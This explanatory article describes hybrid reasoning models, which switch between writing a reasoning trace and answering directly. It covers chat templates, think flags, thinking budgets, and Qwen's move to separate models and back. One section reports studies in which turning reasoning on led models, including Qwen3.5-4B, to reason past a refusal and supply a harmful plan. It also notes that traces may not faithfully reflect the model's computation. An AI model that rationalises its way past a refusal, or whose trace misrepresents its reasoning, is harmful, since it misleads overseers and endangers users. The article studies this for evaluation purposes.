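# Hybrid reasoning models: how open-weight models switch between reasoning and direct answers, and what the switch does to alignment

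## What a hybrid reasoning model is

A hybrid reasoning model is a large language model that can either write out its reasoning at length before it answers or answer directly. Both behaviours come from one set of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and which determine what the model writes. A user or developer chooses between the two behaviours for each request, usually with a single setting.

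Suppose someone asks such a model which date falls 1,000 days after 1 January 2026. In non-reasoning mode, where the model is meant to answer directly, it might reply with just the date, 27 September 2028. In reasoning mode, which some developers call thinking mode, the model first writes a reasoning trace, a block of text between two markers known as think tags. In the trace, it might count 365 days to the start of 2027 and another 365 to the start of 2028, work through the remaining 270 month by month, and then check whether 2028 is a leap year. It is, and a count that leaves out 29 February would give 28 September. After the closing tag, the model gives the same one-line reply. The extra text takes time and costs money, but it gives the model a chance to catch a mistake like the missed leap day.

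How much accuracy the extra text adds depends on how hard the question is. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-4B, a small model in the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. On one set of maths questions, its direct answers averaged 68 words and were right 91.7% of the time. With reasoning on, it wrote about fourteen times as much, averaging 989 words, and was right 97.1% of the time, a gain of about five percentage points. On a much harder set, reasoning raised accuracy from 2.7% to 59.7% and average length from 246 words to 3,933.

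Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Two Modes*, write the arrangement down formally. A model with weights θ receives an input x and a mode m, and produces an output y:

y ~ π_θ(· | x, m), where y = (z, a) if m is ON, and y = a if m is OFF.

Here z is the reasoning trace and a is the final answer. The weights θ are the same in both cases, and only m changes. In practice, m is set by the text the model reads before it starts writing. For Qwen3, turning reasoning off means placing an empty pair of think tags before the answer (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). The two behaviours "can be only a few prompt tokens apart" (*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2026).

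### Terms

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, typically a word or part of one. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Developers measure the length of a trace in tokens, and a thinking budget limits how many tokens the model may use for the trace.

Chain of thought is a broader term than reasoning trace. It means any step-by-step working in words, wherever it appears. Turning reasoning off removes the trace, but *HyperThink* (2026) points out that the answer can still contain chain of thought.

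Training starts with a large body of general text (about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3), and further stages turn the resulting model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example requests with good replies, and training makes those replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them (for instance, by comparing a maths answer with the known solution), and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one writes. The Qwen Team used its largest Qwen3 models to teach the smaller ones both modes this way.

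A model has open weights if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. Qwen3 has open weights, and so does Hermes 4, a family of hybrid models from the American company Nous Research. Open weights make the two modes much easier to study, because an outside researcher can run the same weights twice, change only the setting, and read the whole trace. Closed models do not always allow this. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought and hid the original.

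A system prompt is text that whoever deploys the model places ahead of the conversation to set rules, a tone or a character.

"Alignment" has many meanings, but for hybrid models the relevant one is mostly about observable behavior: whether the model follows instructions, refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones that look harmful, and keeps to a character that the user or the system prompt has requested. Developers disagree about how much a model should refuse. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin et al., 2025) describes its models as "neutrally-aligned", by which Nous Research means that a model should follow its user's values, with few refusals built in. Nous Research therefore intends its models to have a low refusal rate, which some other developers would consider a fault.

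### From separate models to one

The first reasoning models were separate products from chat models. OpenAI announced o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024). On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. GPT-4o, OpenAI's ordinary chat model, averaged 12%. But human raters did not prefer the preview version of o1 on some natural-language tasks, and OpenAI concluded that it did not suit every use. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights in January 2025. Anyone who wanted both careful reasoning and quick, well-written replies had to keep two models and choose between them for each request.

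Hybrids appeared within weeks. Nous Research lists 14 February 2025 as the release date of an 8-billion-parameter preview of DeepHermes 3, a "model with deep reasoning and chat modes". A line in the system prompt switched the mode, and the company's *DeepHermes 3* model card calls DeepHermes 3 one of the first models to combine the two. Ten days later, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) announced "the first hybrid reasoning model on the market". The two claims are compatible if "on the market" means a finished commercial product. Anthropic argued that reasoning should be one ability of a model rather than a separate model, because people use a single brain for quick replies and deep reflection. Developers could set a thinking budget of any size up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output limit of 128,000 tokens.

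In spring 2025, Qwen3 brought the hybrid design to open-weight models ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay from inside the Qwen team, recalls that many members wanted the model itself to work out from the prompt how much reasoning was needed. GLM-4.5 (from the Chinese lab Z.ai), DeepSeek V3.1 and Hermes 4 also combined both modes in one model that summer. Qwen switched to separate reasoning and direct-answer models later that year, but developers kept making hybrids. Wang and colleagues tested some from the newer Qwen3.5 line and Google's Gemma 4 in November 2026.

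### What the switch buys

*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, October 2026) measures the benefit of reasoning with a cooperation test based on a party game about defusing a bomb. Three copies of the same model play together. One can see the bomb but cannot hear. Another holds the manual but can communicate only through 42 hand symbols, which have no agreed meaning at the start. The third can cut the wires but cannot see. An episode ends when a player takes a wrong action or the rounds run out. Qwen-3.8-Flash played the same 216 episodes with reasoning off, with reasoning capped at 4,096 tokens, and with no cap.

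| Reasoning | Success, all episodes | Simpler puzzles | Harder puzzles | Lost by a wrong action | Lost by running out of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20.4% | 26.4% | 8.3% | 97 | 75 |
| Capped at 4,096 tokens | 30.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% | 109 | 41 |
| Uncapped | 59.7% | 64.6% | 50.0% | 27 | 60 |

With reasoning off, Qwen-3.8-Flash came last of the seven models in the study. With reasoning on and no cap on the budget, it beat the reported scores of all but two of the others, though some of the others had run without reasoning. A capped budget made teams act more often but no more accurately, and losses through wrong actions rose slightly. Only the uncapped setting reduced those losses, by nearly three quarters. For this task, at least, the size of the reasoning budget mattered more than simply having reasoning on.

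In all three conditions, every agent had instructions to write its thinking in plain prose before each move. Even the "off" teams therefore had a chain of thought of sorts, which makes the improvement over them more impressive. The result still comes from one model playing one game, and it provides little evidence about easier work.

On easier or more routine work, reasoning may not be worth the extra time. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Reasoning took 7.9 to 37 seconds per question, against 0.05 to 0.19 seconds for a direct answer. It improved partial accuracy at least slightly, but generally did not seem to help the models produce more valid codes. Li and colleagues switched reasoning off for three of their seven models to stay within their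 evaluation budget.

### What fills a reasoning trace

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) examined what longer output contains, since it could simply be more of the same text. The researchers collected 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks, covering logic, mathematics, general knowledge and questions about images. GPT-4o then labelled each response for nine behaviours. In a manual check of 120 responses, the researchers agreed with 95.1% of its decisions on the six behaviours they cared about most.

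Three behaviours were far more common in the reasoning models. The ranges below run across the six benchmarks.

| Behaviour | Typical wording | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | "wait", "let me rethink" | 21–55% | 3–15% |
| Hypothesis testing | "alternatively", "suppose" | 22–52% | 4–18% |
| Expressed doubt | "I'm not sure", "maybe" | 25–85% | 4–28% |

Length explains only part of the difference. When the researchers compared text-only responses of similar length, the gap persisted in every group except the shortest. Planning, by contrast, was about equally common in both kinds of model on the mathematics and general-knowledge tests, appearing in 84% to 92% of responses. Direct answers often set out their steps too, but they mostly don't double back.

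Nyandwi and colleagues mostly compared separately trained models, such as the reasoning and direct-answer versions of Qwen3-4B that Alibaba released after its split. These frequencies therefore describe what reasoning text tends to contain, but do not measure how much a single hybrid changes when a user flips the switch.

These behaviours are also not reliable signs of a correct answer. Among the text-only models, responses that expressed doubt were right 51.4% of the time, and those without it 65.3%. Accuracy was almost the same with and without hypothesis testing. Responses with self-correction were right more often (71.3% against 58.9%), and the link was stronger where the judge had found an error, as one would expect if self-correction is mainly used to repair mistakes. These are correlations, and a hard question may produce both the doubt and the wrong answer. On one logic benchmark,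 the direct-answer models did better overall, at 58.4% against 54.1%. Nyandwi and colleagues also warn that a visible trace may be an incomplete or unfaithful record of the computation behind the answer.

### Two behaviours to build and test

The switch changes the length of the output, its content and often its accuracy, and it can change whether the model behaves safely. Wang and colleagues gave three hybrid models that read both images and text the same harmful requests in each mode. For 24.7% to 30.8% of the requests, one mode produced a safe response and the other an unsafe one. In one case, Qwen3.5-4B correctly refused with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it explained away the problem in its trace and supplied a plan. Among text-only models, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found a higher rate of unsafe answers with reasoning on at all four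 sizes of Qwen3 it tested, although the difference at the largest size, 8 billion parameters, could be due to chance.

Some weaknesses appear in both modes. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how models judge the credibility of sources and found that four hybrid models (three Claude models and Qwen3 32B) barely distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones in either mode. But a developer has to test both modes to learn whether they share a flaw.

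The two modes are also hard to keep separate during training. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that reinforcement learning done entirely with reasoning off can bring reasoning-mode behaviour into the direct answers, so a better score in direct mode does not necessarily reflect new ability. A developer has to get two different behaviours out of one set of weights, knowing that work on either may alter the other, and cannot assume that a model that passes a test in one mode would pass it in the other.

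## Choosing between one model with two modes and two separate models

A developer can train two models instead of fitting both modes into one set of weights. One model always writes a reasoning trace before it answers, while the other, usually called an instruct model, always answers directly. The developer has to choose early, because the choice affects what training data to collect and what users will have to run. Alibaba's Qwen team released hybrids in April 2025, separate models in July 2025, and hybrids again from February 2026.

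### The case for one model

A hybrid model needs half the memory of two separate models of the same size. In July 2025, Qwen released a 235-billion-parameter instruct model whose compact version takes up 220 GB, according to the blogger Simon Willison in *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507*. A user who also wants reasoning needs a second model of the same size and the hardware to run both. A hybrid also makes it easier to change mode partway through a conversation, because a separate model has to process everything written so far before it can reply.

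Both designs also need a way to decide which requests get reasoning. With two models, this choice may be made by a router, a program that reads each request and sends it to one model or the other. The router has to estimate how hard a question is before either model has tried to answer it. With the original Qwen3, a hybrid, the user had to choose, and VentureBeat's *Alibaba's new open source Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 beats Kimi-2 and offers low compute version* counted this as a drawback. But a hybrid can, in principle, make the choice itself. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Native Hybrid Thinking Models*, trained models to decide from the query whether to reason, so that simple questions would not produce long traces.

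A single model can also offer many levels of effort. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, lets the user turn reasoning off or set its effort to any whole number from 1 to 100. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models, reports DeepSeek's finding that efforts of 60 to 80 gave most of the accuracy of the maximum setting for well under half the tokens. Effort levels are only partly an argument for merging, because a model that always reasons can have them too, as Qwen's largest open-weight model does. Merging adds the option to answer without a reasoning trace.

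Anthropic's comparison with the human brain doesn't show that one set of weights can learn both behaviours without loss, though it makes a single model sound natural. Anthropic also observed that prompts generally work similarly in both modes, but gave no figures. If that holds, a company that has refined its prompts for direct answers can turn reasoning on without rewriting them from scratch.

### The case for two models

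Junyang Lin, who worked on Qwen3, makes the fullest argument for separate models in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* (2026). Lin mainly argues that the two modes need opposite habits. A good instruct model is direct and brief, keeps to the requested format, and responds quickly on repetitive work such as rewriting, labelling and filling in support templates. A good reasoning model spends more tokens on hard problems and tries different routes to an answer. Training examples that teach a model to reconsider its first idea help with proofs, but a company that wants a one-word label on each of a million support tickets would pay for extra tokens it doesn't need.

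According to Lin, many of Qwen's commercial customers wanted cheap, high-volume and highly steerable answers, and a reasoning mode gave them no obvious benefit. A reasoning mode can also cause problems. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, for example, reasons at effort 50 by default. If a user has set a low limit on output length, the reasoning trace can use it all up and leave an empty answer, according to vLLM.

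There is some evidence that specialised training improves direct answers. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, University of Texas at Austin, 2026) tested 12 models that produce no text and instead return a probability for each option they are given, in a single step. Their developers had made them by further training general-purpose models, including the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B, for such decisions. On video questions, the specialised model gave better probabilities than its parent in 10 of 12 pairs, although its accuracy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The difference was larger in games that required a long series of moves. Three specialised descendants of Qwen3.8-27B achieved 22.0% to 33.3% of the possible progress, while no other model in the study, including Qwen3.8-27B itself, exceeded 9.7% with reasoning off.

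These models are much narrower than an ordinary instruct model, so the result does not show that separation helped Qwen's instruct models as much. It does suggest that a good hybrid's direct mode can leave a lot of room for improvement. It also suggests a compromise in which one company releases a hybrid and others specialise it.

Separate models also help the developer because work on one cannot damage the other. Lin recalls that separating them let Qwen's teams handle each mode's data and training problems more cleanly.

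### Qwen's reversal and return

Before Qwen3, Alibaba had a separate reasoning model, QwQ, alongside its Qwen2.5 instruct models. Qwen released the Qwen3 hybrids on 29 April 2025. Their training included a stage to fuse the two modes. Lin's conference talk that year, *The Future of Qwen*, presented hybrid thinking as one of the family's strengths.

Qwen replaced its hybrid flagship after less than three months. On 21 July, it released a new version of its 235-billion-parameter model that could only answer directly, and wrote on X that it had "decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode". The team said it had talked with the community and would train the two kinds of model separately to get the best possible quality. Nebius (2025), a cloud provider, reproduced the statement in its guide to the new models. The matching reasoning model followed on 25 July. By 30 July, Qwen had also released a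 30-billion-parameter pair, and Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split "a reversal from Qwen 3 in April". The July models all carry the suffix 2507.

In its documentation, Qwen attributed the change to "input from the community and insights from further research", but did not describe either. Lin's essay gives a fuller explanation, though it is only one person's account. Lin writes that supporting both modes in one model and building a switch between them were easier than getting the data right, because the examples needed for each mode differ substantially. Lin admits that the team "did not get everything right" when it tried to balance merging against the quality and variety of its data. Without careful curation, Lin writes, the result is usually "mediocre in both directions". The reasoning becomes noisy, bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become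 less crisp, less reliable and more expensive than commercial users want.

Lin calls the original ambition of merging the two modes right in concept and does not conclude that merging is a mistake. Lin distinguishes a model with a smooth range of effort from one that behaves like "two awkwardly stitched personalities".

Qwen went back to hybrid models with Qwen3.5. The first model came out on 16 February 2026, and smaller ones followed over the next two weeks. According to Qwen's model card, the 9-billion-parameter version reasons by default and answers directly if the user changes a setting. The two smallest versions, at 2 billion and 0.8 billion parameters, also have both modes but answer directly by default.

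Qwen3.8, from August 2026, is hybrid in some versions and reasoning-only in another. The 27-billion-parameter model is a full hybrid that lets users turn reasoning off for each request or choose from three levels of effort. The downloadable 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship has the same three levels, but Qwen specifies that reasoning "cannot be disabled". Alibaba's paid, hosted version of the flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, does have a direct mode, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists as a reasoning level of "none".

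In the model cards and release notes for these generations, Qwen gives no reason for returning to hybrids or for leaving the direct mode out of the downloadable flagship. Lin's essay doesn't explain these choices either, because its account of Qwen ends with the 2507 models. According to gmagazine, Lin announced his departure from Qwen on 3 March 2026 and wrote the essay as an independent researcher. If so, Qwen3.5 was already out when he wrote it.

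### Testing Lin's explanation

Most of Lin's account is firsthand, and there is little reason to doubt what it says about what the team intended, where it struggled and what its customers asked for. But the claim that merging made both modes worse is about cause and effect, and the essay contains no measurements. The closest thing to a test is Qwen's own comparison of the 2507 models with the April hybrid of the same size. The scores below come from the model cards for Qwen's instruct and reasoning models.

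| Test | April hybrid, reasoning off | Instruct-2507 | April hybrid, reasoning on | Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83.2 | 88.7 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard v2) | 52.0 | 79.2 | 61.5 | 79.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 62.9 | 77.5 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 24.7 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 32.9 | 51.8 | 55.7 | 74.1 |
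| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 12.2 | 54.3 | not given | not given |

After the split, the instruct model scored higher than the hybrid's direct mode on 27 of 28 tests, and the reasoning model scored higher than the hybrid's reasoning mode on all 25 of its tests. At first sight, this fits Lin's explanation, since both modes should improve after the split if merging had held them back.

But any better-trained pair of models would show the same pattern, and Qwen changed much more than the number of models. It had spent a further three months on reasoning, and it warns of "an increased thinking length" in the new reasoning model's card. Willison notes in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507* that Qwen also increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from 32,768 tokens to 262,144. When Willison asked the new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it reasoned for 166 seconds.

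The SimpleQA result is the clearest sign that Qwen changed more than the separation of the modes. SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, and the instruct model's score was more than four times the hybrid's. Separating the two modes might stop them from interfering with each other, but it seems unlikely to teach a model so many new facts. Qwen also reports "substantial gains in long-tail knowledge coverage" for the instruct model, which suggests new training data.

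Two other details fit Lin's explanation badly. Lin associates a good instruct model with crisp, brief and reliable answers, but the instruct model's largest gains were in mathematics and logic puzzles. Its score on one set of logic puzzles rose from 37.7 to 95.0, while its instruction-following score rose by 5.5 points. Qwen recommends asking the instruct model to "reason step by step" when testing it on maths, so part of that gain may come from the model writing out its working in the answer. The gap between direct answers and reasoning on the 2025 AIME shrank from 57 points in the hybrid to 22 in the separate models, which is odd if they were separated to let each specialise. And while Lin describes the reasoning of a badly merged model as bloated, the separate reasoning model wrote longer traces than the hybrid. The extra length may have been useful, but this is impossible to check because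 Qwen's cards do not report how many tokens either version used per question.

The return to hybrids provides a similar comparison in the opposite direction. Qwen's card for Qwen3.5-9B sets it beside the separate 30-billion-parameter reasoning model from July 2025. The newer hybrid scored 91.5 against 88.9 on IFEval and 83.2 against 63.1 on a mathematics competition, and was almost level on programming (65.6 against 66.0). Anyone who credits the July 2025 gains to separation would, by the same reasoning, have to credit these to merging. Neither inference is sound, since newer Qwen models tend to be better whatever their design. (The sizes are also less far apart than they look, because the older model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.)

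The narrower claim that a merged model needs carefully balanced data is still plausible. Qwen3.5 is compatible with it if the team had solved its data problems by then. But the claim is hard to disprove, because one can always use data quality to explain why a hybrid turned out well or badly. Alibaba has not disclosed how it trained Qwen3.8-Max. A proper test would start from one base model, use the same examples for both designs, and vary only whether they go into one model or two. Academic groups have begun to run such controlled experiments on smaller models.

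### What other developers do

Most of the other well-known open-weight families have settled on hybrids, though they differ in how much control they offer.

| Open-weight model | Reasoning settings |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai, 2025) | On or off |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | On or off |
| DeepSeek V4 | Off, high or maximum |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (2026) | Off, or any effort from 1 to 100 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | On or off |
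| Qwen3.5 (2026) | On or off, with a default that depends on size |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | Off, or one of three effort levels |
| Qwen3.8 flagship (2026) | Always on, with three effort levels |
| Qwen3-Omni | Separate instruct and reasoning models |

DeepSeek has moved furthest towards the smooth range of effort that Lin describes. V3.1, which NVIDIA (2025) lists as an August 2025 release with a hybrid thinking mode, had a simple on-off switch. For V4, DeepSeek recommended the direct mode for routine tasks and low-risk decisions, the high setting for complex problems and planning, and the maximum for exploring the model's limits. In a separate document about V4, DeepSeek says it aimed to balance reasoning ability against output length. This is the closest any of these developers comes to explaining the design in its release documents, and it concerns efficiency more than quality.

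The evidence for newer GLM models is weaker. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) questioned GLM-5.3-Flash with and without reasoning, but they obtained the answers without reasoning by reading the model's next-token probabilities, which is possible with nearly any open-weight model. Their experiment therefore does not establish that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3-Flash to answer directly.

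Developers still release separate models. Qwen3-Omni, which handles audio and video as well as text, comes as separate instruct and reasoning models, and *S1Arena-MM* tested both in 2026. The downloadable Qwen3.8 flagship also has only one mode in practice.

### When each choice is reasonable

A hybrid makes most sense for a general assistant that receives easy and hard questions in the same conversation, especially if its users run it on their own hardware and have room for only one model. The developer needs enough good data for both modes and the resources to test both after every change. The spread of hybrids since 2025 suggests that several labs think they can meet these conditions, but their models may still perform worse than two separate models would.

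Separate models are a better choice when most of the work is of one kind. A company that mostly labels documents gains little from a reasoning mode, and can use an instruct model or train a hybrid further for its own task. Separate models also make sense for a developer that has not yet worked out the right data for a merged model, which is roughly how Lin describes Qwen's position in 2025.

A reasoning-only model with several effort levels may be enough for long agent tasks, where the model takes many steps and uses tools. Qwen warns that lower effort does not always save time on these tasks, because a model that analyses too little fails more often and has to retry. A direct mode would be of limited use there, and a developer who leaves it out doesn't have to train and test it.

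## Building the switch: chat templates, flags and reasoning budgets

A hybrid model's mode depends only on the text it reads before it starts generating, so a developer who builds a switch has to choose that text and train the model to respond to it.

A program called a chat template produces the text. The software that runs a model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled by source as system, user or assistant (the model itself). The template joins the messages into one string, with markers around each message. These markers can affect how the model processes a message. In 13 of the 25 open-weight models that Li and colleagues tested, the same text had a distinct internal representation when the template marked it as the model's own. Developers usually publish the template alongside the weights, and anyone can edit it.

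### One question in both modes

Suppose a user asks Qwen3 which date falls 1,000 days after 1 January 2026. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) reproduces the template lines needed to work out what the model reads in each mode.

| Piece of the string, in order | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A marker that opens a turn, then the word "user" | Same |
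| 2 | "Which date falls 1,000 days after 1 January 2026?" | Same |
| 3 | A marker that closes the turn | Same |
| 4 | A marker that opens a turn, then the word "assistant" | Same |
| 5 | Nothing | An opening think tag, a blank line, a closing think tag and another blank line |
| What the model then writes | An opening think tag, the reasoning trace, a closing think tag and the answer | The answer |

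The only difference is the empty think block at the end. With reasoning on, the model writes the opening tag itself and fills the block. With reasoning off, the template has already opened and closed the block, so the model continues as if it had finished reasoning.

This works because Qwen trained the model on examples of the same form. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the direct-answer examples kept an empty think block in front of the answer. Every response therefore had the same layout in both modes, and a developer could prevent reasoning by supplying the block in advance. The block makes a trace unlikely but does not forbid reasoning, which can continue in the answer. After some kinds of further training, Qwen3 models even close a think block that the template had already closed, in up to 69.9% of outputs in one experiment from *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*

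The template of QwQ, Qwen's earlier reasoning model, did the reverse. It ended every prompt with an opening think tag, so the model always began inside a reasoning trace. People other than a model's developer can close such a tag. *server*, a change to the code of llama.cpp (a program for running models on one's own computer), adds the closing tag when a user turns reasoning off for a model with DeepSeek-R1's prompt format. DeepSeek built R1 to reason every time, so this changes the prompt as a switch would, but without the training that normally goes with it.

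There is some evidence that an empty block can work on a model sold as reasoning-only. Lin and colleagues put one in the prompt of the reasoning version of Qwen3-Omni in their *S1Arena-MM* tests. It was slightly more accurate than the separate instruct version on images (57.5% against 54.3%) and video (59.6% against 58.2%), but less accurate on audio (59.8% against 62.5%). However, they read the probabilities of the possible answers immediately after the block, so the model couldn't start reasoning in its answer, as it could in ordinary use.

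### Who controls the switch

Besides using an empty think block, developers have put the switch in the user's message or the system prompt, or left the decision to the model.

| Design | Example | Change to the text | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag in a message | Qwen3 | "/think" or "/no_think" in a user or system message | The user, or the developer through the system prompt |
| Template argument | Qwen3, Qwen3.8-27B | An empty think block when reasoning is off | The developer of the application |
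| System prompt | Hermes 4 | An instruction to reason at length between think tags | Whoever writes the system prompt |
| Effort level | Qwen3.8 | An instruction that names the level | The developer, or the user if the application offers a menu |
| Model's own choice | Qwen3 and Hermes 4 with reasoning on | None for the individual question | The model |

A flag gives the user the most direct control, since they can type it at the end of a question without any special button. But the model receives the flag as part of the message and has to be trained to treat it as a command. Qwen later dropped the design. Its documentation for Qwen3.6, reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*, states that the model does not officially support the flags. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a community project, has restored a similar feature. Its template looks for a tag in the message, sets the mode accordingly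 and deletes the tag before the model receives the message, so the model doesn't have to be trained to interpret it.

A template argument is a setting that an application sends with the conversation. Qwen's is called `enable_thinking`, and setting it to false adds the empty block. The application's developer decides whether users can change it. LM Studio, an app for running models locally, gives users of Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model an on-off control for reasoning, a menu of effort levels and a setting for keeping old traces.

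Hermes 4 uses the system prompt as its switch. The model card for Nous Research's *Hermes-4-14B* gives a prompt that describes the model as a "deep thinking AI", permits very long chains of thought and asks for them between think tags. Developers can write this prompt in full or have the template add it with the argument `thinking=True`. Instructions added before or after it can change the style and effort of the reasoning. To turn reasoning off, developers leave the prompt out. The card's example of an ordinary chat ends at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, whereas Qwen3's template adds an empty think block after that marker when reasoning is off. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models also use the system prompt as their switch.

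Nous Research built this version of Hermes 4 on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, before Qwen's assistant training. The same starting weights have supported two different switches, which suggests that the choice of switch depends more on the later training and the template than on the architecture.

Effort levels also work through instructions. Qwen lists three levels for Qwen3.8-27B: "xhigh" (the default), "medium" and "low". According to *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM*, another community project, the template puts Qwen's official instruction for the chosen level into the system block. This mechanism doesn't count tokens, so choosing a level asks the model for more or less reasoning but cannot guarantee a particular length. In edwardyoon79's *Update chat_template.jinja*, a discussion page for the model, one user complains that they can't control how much it reasons,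 even on simple tasks. This complaint doesn't show how often the levels fail, but one would expect this kind of failure from an instruction.

In the last design, the model chooses whether to reason. Hugging Face points out that Qwen3 can do this when `enable_thinking` is true, because the template no longer forces an opening think tag. Nous Research likewise describes the format that Hermes 4 uses "when the model chooses to deliberate". In practice, Qwen3 may rarely skip reasoning on its own, since Qwen trained it to reason by default when a message has no flag. Jiang, Wu and colleagues implemented this design more fully by training models to judge whether each query needs reasoning.

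### Changing mode during a conversation

A long conversation can contain conflicting flags if users put them in their messages. Under Qwen3's rule, the most recent flag applies. For example, if a user sends four messages, with "/no_think" in the first, "/think" in the third and no flag in the others, the model should answer the first two directly and reason about the last two.

The template does not enforce this rule, so Qwen had to train the model to follow it. The team inserted flags at random into the user's messages in multi-turn conversations and trained on responses that followed the most recent flag. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* also describes an in-house test, ThinkFollow, which uses conversations with randomly inserted flags to measure whether the model switches modes correctly. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after the stage that merged the two modes and 98.9 after a later stage of general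 reinforcement learning.

If the score is a percentage of correct switches, the error rate fell from about one in nine to one in ninety. This large improvement is unsurprising, because Qwen's reinforcement learning rewarded the model for obeying the flags. Training on the measured skill is a sensible way to make a switch reliable, but it makes the score a poor guide to unfamiliar cases. ThinkFollow covers flags in user messages, so a high score does not show that the model handles a conflict between a flag and the template argument. The result also comes from the developer's own test of one model size.

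An application that uses the template argument sends the setting with every request, and the template adds or omits the empty block accordingly, so the mode does not depend on the model following a rule from earlier in the conversation. This may be one advantage of the later Qwen models' design, although it takes the choice away from users whose application has no control for the setting.

### Earlier reasoning traces

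The model has no memory of a conversation apart from the text it receives, so the template also needs a rule for handling traces from earlier turns. Deleting them all saves space but can remove a plan that the model is still carrying out.

Qwen3's template searches backwards for the user's latest message, skipping results returned by tools such as a search engine or calculator. It keeps every reasoning trace after that message and deletes the earlier ones. If a user asks for a travel plan and the model calls three tools to prepare it, the model can still read its first trace after the third call. Once the user asks something new, the template deletes those traces and keeps only the answers. Hugging Face argues that this saves tokens and stops stale reasoning from affecting a new task.

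Qwen3.6 kept this behaviour as the default but added a `preserve_thinking` option that keeps traces from the whole conversation. Changing the template was not enough, so Qwen also trained the model to use old traces. According to the documentation that Unsloth reproduces, keeping them can make an agent's decisions more consistent and often reduces total token use, because the model does not repeat its earlier reasoning.

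Keeping traces can also save computation. A server normally stores its intermediate results for text it has already processed and can reuse them as long as the beginning of the string stays the same. When a template deletes an old trace, the server has to reprocess everything after the deletion. Deleting traces therefore shortens the conversation but can make the next turn slower to start.

By August 2026, Qwen had made preservation the default in Qwen3.8-27B. This could use up much of the context window. Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning per response when the window holds a million tokens, and four traces of that length would not fit. Most traces are far shorter, but a developer with long conversations still has a reason to turn preservation off. Hermes 4 offers the same choice through the `keep_cots` argument.

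With preservation, turning reasoning off midway through a conversation also leaves the earlier traces in place. The new turn starts with an empty think block, but the model can still read its full reasoning from previous turns. Whether this makes it more likely to reason in its answer would have to be tested on multi-turn conversations rather than single questions.

### Thinking budgets

Qwen3 enforces a thinking budget in four steps:

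1. The user or developer chooses a maximum number of tokens for the trace.
2. The model starts reasoning normally, while the software counts the tokens.
3. If the trace reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts a fixed sentence and a closing think tag.
4. The model writes its answer from whatever reasoning it has completed.

The inserted sentence is written in the first person, as if the model had generated it. It begins "Considering the limited time by the user, I have to give the solution" and says the answer will be based on the reasoning so far. The sentence includes a reason for the abrupt ending, but the model did not end the reasoning itself. Training a model to end its own reasoning within a limit is a different technique.

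According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, this ability "is not explicitly trained" and emerges from merging the two modes. This is plausible because the model has learned to answer after both complete and empty traces, and an interrupted trace lies somewhere between the two. As evidence, the report shows that the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose smoothly with its budget on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. This establishes that budgets work for that model, but showing that merging the modes caused the ability would also require interrupting a comparable model trained only to reason.

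A budget can also limit reasoning that doesn't help. Qwen capped traces at 8,192 tokens when it tested how well its models find information in very long texts. Reasoning still lowered the largest model's average score from 95.0 to 92.2, and Qwen suggests the trace may interfere with retrieval.

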